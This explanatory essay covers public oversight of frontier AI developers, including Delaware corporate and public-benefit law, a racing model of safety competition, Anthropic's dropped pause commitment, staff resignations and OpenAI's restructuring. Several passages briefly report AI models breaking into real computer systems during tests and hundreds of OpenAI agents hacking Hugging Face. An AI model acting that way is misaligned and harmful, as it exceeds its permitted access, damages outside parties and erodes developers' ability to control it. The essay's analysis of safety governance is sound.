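# Public oversight of AGI development and the separation of commercial interests from safety decisions

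## Who makes the decisions about advanced AI, and what public oversight would mean

Public oversight of AI development is the power of bodies answerable to the public to see, question, change or stop what frontier developers do. Frontier developers are the companies or public bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of them are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, includes AGI in its mission statement. Calls for public oversight often come with calls for separation, an arrangement in which the people who make or review safety decisions do not gain from the revenue those decisions affect.

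The developer of each new model decides whether to train it, whether to release it, who may use it and for what, and whether to slow down or stop. Once training ends, the company can also choose to use the model internally before anyone outside knows it exists, which is called internal deployment. Any of these choices becomes a safety decision when it depends on the risk of serious harm. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or criminals exploit them, so whoever approves its release is weighing that benefit against that risk for everyone who owns a computer.

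Few organisations can make such choices. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) studies three prominent startups: OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Google and Meta build large models inside much bigger businesses, and China has several developers of its own. The list is short because development is so expensive. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, put $41 billion into OpenAI in a single investment, according to the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*).

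Decisions about advanced AI affect a very large number of people. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early November, Adam Fry, who runs the company's consumer products, put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). That is roughly one in seven people worldwide, and a serious accident could also affect the rest, who have never agreed to any terms of service.

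### How an ordinary company decides

Delaware law matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated under it. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a company's board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. The board also hires and fires the top executives. Stockholders do not run the company, but they elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. So executives will normally decide whether a model is ready, but the board can overrule or replace them, and whoever controls enough votes can replace the board.

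Voting control differs from company to company. Fan and Nguyen write that in a typical startup, venture capital firms ask for board seats in return for their money and, as a group, often hold most of the voting power. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares that carry ten votes each, which gave him majority control with 13.6% of the company's equity at the time of a lawsuit that the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 2024.

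Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for someone else. *The Delaware Way*, a guide the state publishes, explains both. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and courts step in only for gross negligence. Loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders and not to use their position to enrich themselves. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most directors have no conflict of interest and they act carefully and in good faith.

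The Meta lawsuit tested whether those duties extend to harm outside the company. The plaintiff, James McRitchie, argued that most of Meta's stockholders hold shares across the whole market, so damage Meta does to society harms them through their other investments. He argued that directors who served these stockholders properly would therefore have to consider the whole economy. His complaint drew on press reports about Meta's internal research, including a finding that Instagram use made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The judge dismissed the case in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. He did not deny that the problem exists. It is an example of an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A factory that saves money with a dirtier process,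 for instance, keeps the whole saving but spreads the cost of the pollution across the neighbourhood. The opinion lists the usual remedies, including regulation and taxes, and adds that founders who want directors to serve wider interests can write that into the company's charter.

The law does not force a company to release a dangerous model. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that boards may reduce the harm their companies do to outsiders but are not required to. A board that delays a launch because an accident would ruin the company's reputation faces little legal risk under the business judgment rule. But an ordinary board has no obligation to delay for the sake of the people who would be hurt.

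### What a public benefit corporation changes

Since 2013, Delaware has allowed companies to incorporate as public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute does not rank these three.

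The same statute gives directors broad protection. They meet their duties whenever a balancing decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe outsiders no duty on account of the public benefit, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue the board for striking the balance badly, though that person can still sue the company for the injury under other law. Only stockholders can enforce the balancing duty, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. For a private company worth $500 billion, about what Ebrahim reports for OpenAI early in 2026, 2% is $10 billion. A stock market listing would lower the threshold to $2 million, but plaintiffs would still have to be stockholders.

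Disclosure requirements are also limited. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it has to publish that report only if its charter or bylaws require it.

Courts had said almost nothing about the duties of PBC directors until July 29, 2026, when the Court of Chancery issued its first decision on them. As Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, MPower Financing, a student lender, was running short of cash and accepted financing from two existing lenders that could raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors approved the deal, and other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty, because considering only price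 would contradict their duty to balance different interests. It then applied the statutory shield and dismissed the claims. The plaintiffs had challenged only the committee's search for a better price, not its balancing of the other interests.

Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as giving boards "significant protection and flexibility". A board that turns down revenue to avoid a catastrophe is on firmer legal ground in a public benefit corporation than in other companies. The same is very probably true of a board that studies the risk and launches anyway. The MPower case was about financing, and we can only guess how a judge would treat a decision to release a dangerous model.

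### Should those affected have a say?

Corporate law settles who makes decisions about advanced AI, but who ought to make them is a question for political philosophy. The most directly relevant argument is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the Codex of Justinian. They illustrate it with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain and others get worse storms, but nobody outside Texas has any lawful way to object. Much the same complaint can be made about frontier AI developers.

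The simple version of the principle covers too many decisions. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them deeply, but, as Robert Nozick pointed out, nobody thinks they should get a vote. Robert Dahl, whom many credit with the modern formulation, limited the principle to the decisions of governments. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, defends a version between these two, in which a person should be able to influence an organisation, including a private company, if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect that person's important interests. People can have this influence without a vote, through representatives or through rules that require decision-makers to take account of the people they affect. Saunders-Hastings and Reich, in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, defend a similar extension to private charity, because the reasons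 for objecting to power over people who have no influence on it are not specific to governments.

Fung's version suits a product that a billion people use every week better than it suits a low-probability catastrophe. Robert Goodin argued that because nobody can know who is affected until after a decision, everyone who might be affected should be included, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Fung prefers to adjust who is included as effects appear. If one town begins building power plants that send toxins into the next, for example, the neighbours gain a claim to be heard. This is sensible for pollution that people can measure and then stop, but if a harm might happen only once and be irreversible, people would gain that claim too late. Melissa Lane's account of climate change, which Fung and Gray summarise, offers a solution because she counts exposure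 to a risk of harm as one way of being affected.

Some philosophers reject the principle itself. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* examines the reasons given for it, such as the protection of interests and self-government, and finds that none explains why being affected should entitle anyone to take part in the decision. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, separates who should make a decision from how they should make it. For example, a university department may choose a new lecturer without giving every colleague a vote, but it should take all their interests into account. She thinks the principle works better as an answer to the second question than to the first, though even there it has exceptions.

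That weaker reading may be enough for AI. Public oversight requires that somebody with power over the developer has the job of protecting the people at risk and has to answer to them. It does not require a referendum on every model. Even a critic of the principle can reach the same conclusion for a different reason, since a right not to suffer serious harm from strangers gives a government reason to act whether or not the victims were entitled to a say.

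### The case for leaving the decisions with companies

Private developers already face constraints from law and competition. *The Delaware Way* stresses that directors may not break the law for profit. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to see that the company complies with the regulations that apply to it. Ebrahim notes that plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, psychological manipulation and negligence. Customers can also switch to a competitor. Fung and Gray report objections in principle from Anna Stilz, who argues that churches, universities and corporations can legitimately govern themselves without being democracies, and that giving outsiders influence over a group can undermine its self-determination.

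Governments also bring dangers. Officials who control the most capable models could use them against political opponents, and no higher authority could stop them the way a government can stop a company. Less drastically, an agency may succumb to regulatory capture and serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. It may also be too cautious and block useful systems, because officials take the blame for accidents but get no credit when cures arrive on time.

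The existing checks protect against some kinds of harm better than others. They work tolerably well for injuries that a court can trace to a product and put a price on. Damages are little use when the losses from a disaster exceed the company's assets. Customers have only a weak reason to punish a company for a risk that falls mainly on strangers, and most users are not paying customers. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives just over 100 million subscribers among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. A duty to obey the law adds nothing where legislators have passed no law on the decision. Fung treats the adequacy of ordinary law as an empirical question, and doubts it because companies now operate across borders and governments cannot. He concedes that he gives readers who reject his picture of weakened states no reason to change their minds.

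The fear of state control is a strong argument against a government building or commanding the models itself, but a much weaker one against a right to inspect them or delay a release, since the company would still build and sell them.

### Oversight and separation

Under public oversight, a company still makes its own decisions, but a body answerable to the public can demand documents, order changes or, if it has the authority, stop the company from training, using or releasing a model. Separating commercial interests from safety decisions means giving those decisions to other people or cutting what the current decision-makers stand to earn from them.

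Public oversight and the separation of commercial interests from safety decisions can each exist without the other. Suppose a regulator can block any release, but executives paid largely in stock decide what to test and which results to submit. The public has oversight, but the regulator's view of the risk will depend heavily on what people with money at stake chose to measure. Now suppose a company gives all release decisions to five people on fixed salaries, with no shares, who pick their own successors and publish nothing. None of them profits from a launch, but nobody outside can find out how they reason or remove them if they reason badly.

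Actual arrangements tend to have only one of these features, or neither. OpenAI's 2025 plan to restructure depended on the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Frazier, 2025, *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*). This gave public officials some oversight of the company's legal form, but that is far from judging individual models. Meta did the opposite of separating commercial interests from safety decisions. According to Laster, its guidelines required outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock and directors employed by the company to own at least $4 million. The usual reason for such a rule is that directors look after stockholders better when their own money is at risk, but it also gives them a financial reason to favor a launch when they make safety decisions.

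Becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC) does not by itself create public oversight or separate commercial interests from safety decisions. It gives no public body new power over the company, and directors can still have a financial stake in the decisions they make. Under the Delaware Code, owning stock does not alone give a director a conflict of interest when the board balances profit against the public benefit. A director with millions of dollars in shares can therefore vote to release a model and still, ordinarily, count as disinterested.

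## How commercial incentives affect decisions about safety

The strength of a company's incentive to put other people at risk depends on how much money is involved.

### A worked example

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model ready and could spend one more month testing it. Releasing it now would earn the company an extra $10 billion but add a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $20 trillion of harm, about two thirds of what the American economy produces in a year.

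Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could gain $10 billion by releasing a model a month early, with a 0.1% chance of causing a $20 trillion loss to society. Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $20 trillion, or $20 billion, which is twice the company's gain. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only about 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. On average, its owners gain about $9 billion by releasing early, while society as a whole, including the company, loses $10 billion unless the earlier access is worth more than that to users. The early release can therefore be profitable for the owners even if everyone in the company is careful, well informed and agrees on the 0.1% risk.

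The release breaks even for the company at a 1% chance of the accident and for society at 0.05%. Between those two figures, the company gains from a release that leaves the world worse off. Twelve releases that each carry a 0.1% risk bring the chance of at least one accident to about 1.2%.

Liability has a limited effect on this result when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If courts award no damages and the accident costs the company a fifth of its value in lost customers, its expected loss is $200 million. If courts make it pay for all the harm, its expected loss rises only to $1 billion, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the other $19 trillion. Liability works much better for harms that the company can afford. With a 3% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm, a fully liable company would face the same $15 billion expected loss as society, and it would wait.

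A law could also require the company to carry insurance. At a fair price, insuring the full $20 trillion would cost $20 billion, and the company would wait, but no insurer could pay such a claim. Insuring $2 trillion would cost $2 billion. Adding the $1 billion that the company still stands to lose on its own account brings the total to $3 billion, far less than the $10 billion gain from an early release. The required cover would have to reach $9 trillion before an early release stopped being profitable.

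A more valuable company has more to lose. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A company of that size would have an expected loss of $1.5 billion, and at $10 trillion the expected loss would equal the gain from a month's head start. But the head start is probably worth more to a bigger company. If it is always worth 1% of the company's value, the company breaks even at a 1% risk at any size up to $20 trillion.

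Paying the people who approve releases a fixed salary would remove their personal financial interest in the $10 billion, but the board that appoints them would still take that money into account.

### The racing model

The people who run the company would suffer the disaster too, which gives them a reason to be careful that the example ignores. Competition can outweigh even that reason. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and in the model every team loses everything if any team causes a disaster.

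Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between zero and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". Enmity is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide for a team to close by skipping precautions.

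Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Extra teams raise this chance because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by lowering its safety.

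The danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones cut back on safety to catch up. If every team's capability is visible to all, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, but it also cuts back on safety when the gap between them is small. The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from the formulas with enmity set to 1 and μ set to 2.

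| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom wins against many others. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

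The result on information is awkward for people who want developers to disclose more. Benton (2026), for example, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies should reveal how fast their models are improving. But the model only covers what competitors learn about one another's capabilities, and a regulator could receive that information in confidence. The model does not cover information about precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy hinders the trust that an agreement to slow down would need.

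The results depend most on the assumption that the first developer to cross a single finish line settles the outcome for everybody. Today several developers release new AI systems every few months and earn money at the same time, so losing a month hurts a developer but isn't final. The model would fit better if one company's AI became able to build its own successors faster than rivals could follow, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

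Armstrong and colleagues also assume that precautions always cost speed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic dispute this, saying that more powerful models are mostly also better at following users' intentions. To the extent that they are right, some safety work also improves the product, and companies will do that work for commercial reasons.

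The model leaves out governments, small accidents that teams could learn from, and differences in how much teams care about safety, so its percentages are not forecasts. It does show that a team with no shareholders would still cut corners on safety if it distrusted its rivals enough, and separating safety decisions from revenue would not prevent that.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

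The best-documented case of competition changing a safety policy is that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It was an early safety framework, which is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the company's original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind.

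Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, without that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide list unilaterally. The policy attributes this to a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research.

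Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, because the research organisation RAND had described the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

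These arguments are about safety, and the people who made them may well believe them. But Anthropic also concedes in the policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A week before the change, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

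Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind; it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". In the racing model's terms, the safety level it promises now depends partly on its rivals, because it will aim to follow the stricter recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also took on new duties, including risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, outside review of those reports.

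The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that the company had broken its word. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and by late May it had issued three more versions. Commitments that the company can revise whenever it likes are least reliable when they become expensive to keep.

### Resignations and accusations

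Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate.

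*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Two of its senior researchers publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In the fuller version that Newport quotes, he added that Anthropic "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more intelligent than people. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

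David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken". He objected mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

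Coxon and Robinson saw the companies from the inside, but their accounts are mostly judgements about motives and priorities. The companies' actions are easier to establish, and they provide mixed evidence. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after pledging it 20% of the company's computing power the year before, and disbanded a successor team in February 2026, according to The Next Web. A reorganisation does not prove that a company is doing less safety work, but dissolving a team that had been promised a fifth of the company's computing power is hard to explain as a routine change.

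Companies evidently do sometimes slow down despite commercial pressure. OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. She also reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. But in all these cases the company itself decided when to stop and when to start again.

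The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, several campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

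*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's three charges: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its safety policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's own documents confirm that it dropped the pause commitment, but they do not support the signatories' word "quietly", since the company announced the change and explained it at length. The charges about lobbying and investors remain accusations here. The list of names shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but few signatories have watched the company make a decision.

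### Do customers and courts reward safety?

Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, because no business wants to buy a model that leaks its data or attacks its suppliers. Anthropic reports that it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because of its safety policy. It also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, which it calls a "race to the top".

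Critics who accuse Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors and employees implicitly accept part of this argument, since the branding would be pointless if a reputation for safety had no value. But a reputation depends on what outsiders can see, and before a disaster they can't easily tell a careful company from a lucky one. Anthropic has had no incident as serious as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, though Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic, attributes that partly to luck.

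A company can lose a very large customer by holding to limits on how its models are used. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over whether it could use the company's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute was about permitted uses, not the risk of an accident. Investors put a record $81 billion into Anthropic a few months after the company disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. Perhaps they thought it had handled the incidents well, or perhaps they cared more about growth.

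Lawmakers could strengthen liability. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued in Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car* that transparency and liability together would make the companies in the AI race more careful. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included both, despite opposition from most of the technology industry, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Even a law like that could not make a company pay more in damages than it is worth.

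### The argument for staying at the frontier

Safety-minded people who build frontier models usually argue that somebody will build them anyway. They say that if a careful company drops out, others will carry on with less care, and the careful company will lose its influence on policy and the models it needs for research.

The racing model partly supports this. In the model, only the winner's safety level matters, so everyone is safer if a careful team wins instead of a careless one. But each precaution lowers a team's score, so a careful team can win only if it is capable enough to make up the difference. Adding a competitor also tends to make the others take more risks, and Anthropic added one when its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021.

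The case for Anthropic depends heavily on how much it has changed its rivals' behaviour. The spread of safety frameworks counts in its favour, as do the laws in California and New York that now require developers to publish them. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment counts against it, because in that instance its rivals influenced what Anthropic did.

In the open letter *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) notes that each American company claims it must reach AGI first because only it would use the technology morally. A company that believes this will find a reason to continue in almost any circumstances, unless it says in advance what would make it stop, as Anthropic did in its original commitment.

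Bengio published the letter on October 8, 2026. He thinks safety work inside the companies has failed to slow the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He does not condemn those who stay at the companies, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has a stake in whether they stay, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that it needs people like them.

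Some of the best replies to Bengio predate his piece. According to Benton, many safety researchers feel that if they quit, less conscientious people will replace them, and that if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm. Hubinger and Marks spoke out while keeping their jobs, and their agreement made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, without having to resign.

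The effect of a resignation depends on who leaves. A company may slow down a little when someone who trains models quits, as Coxon did, until it finds a replacement, but if a safety researcher quits, the next model will probably come out on the same date with one fewer person to check it. Benton responded by joining METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. He doubts there will be political will to restrain these companies while nobody outside them can see what they are building.

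## Nonprofit control of a commercial company: OpenAI

Putting a charity in charge of a company is one way to keep investors from controlling its safety decisions. OpenAI has worked this way since 2019, and two state attorneys general now oversee what remains of the arrangement.

### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to its purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

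In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. Investors' returns were capped, initially at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also reserved AGI for itself. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring.

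The ceiling on investors' returns was designed for a future in which AGI earns more than any company ever has. An investor who had reached it would gain nothing from further profit and would have no financial reason to hurry. Below the ceiling, investors had the same incentives as in any other company.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). The directors did not need anyone's permission. Microsoft had promised the company about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

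Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors reversed the dismissal because almost all of the company's employees would otherwise have left. No court had overturned the decision, and no investor had outvoted them. Their legal duty to act for humanity gave them no power to make employees stay, and Microsoft's job offer made it easy to leave.

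This was less clearly a defeat for safety, because people who were there disagree about the cause. A law firm that OpenAI's board hired afterwards concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

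Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in May 2026 that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, Harrison Dupré reports.

The staff revolt of 2023 doesn't show that employees would resist every safety decision. The directors had removed a popular chief executive and never gave the staff a detailed explanation. A delay to one model, for a stated reason, would be much easier for employees to accept.

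Murati was testifying in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to remove Altman and undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The verdict therefore did not settle whether the conversion had betrayed the charity.

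### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and pay for projects in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, and she and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and on October 28 completed a different restructuring, which it calls the recapitalisation.

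The attorneys general had leverage because they supervise charities and could have gone to court over the terms on which OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its rights. Investors would have hesitated to put billions into a company facing that legal threat. The table, based on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows what changed.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
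| Nonprofit's power | Controls the management of the business | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints the directors and must approve safety decisions |
| Mission or profit? | Mission first | Directors balance them | Mission only for safety and security; otherwise directors balance them |
| Profits above the ceiling | Go to the nonprofit | No ceiling | No ceiling |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
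| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus profits above the ceiling | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would require average growth of about 17% a year.

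The stake gives the Foundation a financial interest in launches. A risky early release that raised the expected value of the owners' shares by a total of $9 billion would be worth about $2.3 billion to it. The money would go to good causes, which may make the incentive harder to resist, since a director could sincerely believe that another $2.3 billion for medical research serves humanity. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the right to extra shares also rewards speed. That seems a smaller problem, because the value of that right depends on the share price in 2040, and a catastrophe would hurt that price far more than a late launch would.

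### What OpenAI promised California

OpenAI's promises are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware obtained a similar set.

As long as the Foundation holds special Class N shares, Clause 2 gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. Investors can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds vote of the stockholders, who may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation's 26% counts in that vote, the other stockholders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director without its support. The Foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director they find too cautious but couldn't install one they prefer.

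Clause 3 gives the company and the Foundation the same mission and preserves its wording in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The removal is telling, but a shorter public statement does not amend the certificate.

Clause 8 is the most unusual. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, rather than balancing it against stockholders' financial interests as they usually would. A director who votes for an early launch because a competitor is about to take the market breaks this rule, but one who does so believing that humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead does not. Each leading American developer makes a similar claim about itself, so the rule will be hard to enforce against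 directors who word their reasons carefully.

Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors of the Foundation, a charity, who oversee how OpenAI develops and deploys models. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. The exact scope of the committee's authority is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 resolution that defines it.

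The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. He receives the information the company regularly shares with its directors and any additional safety information it gives them.

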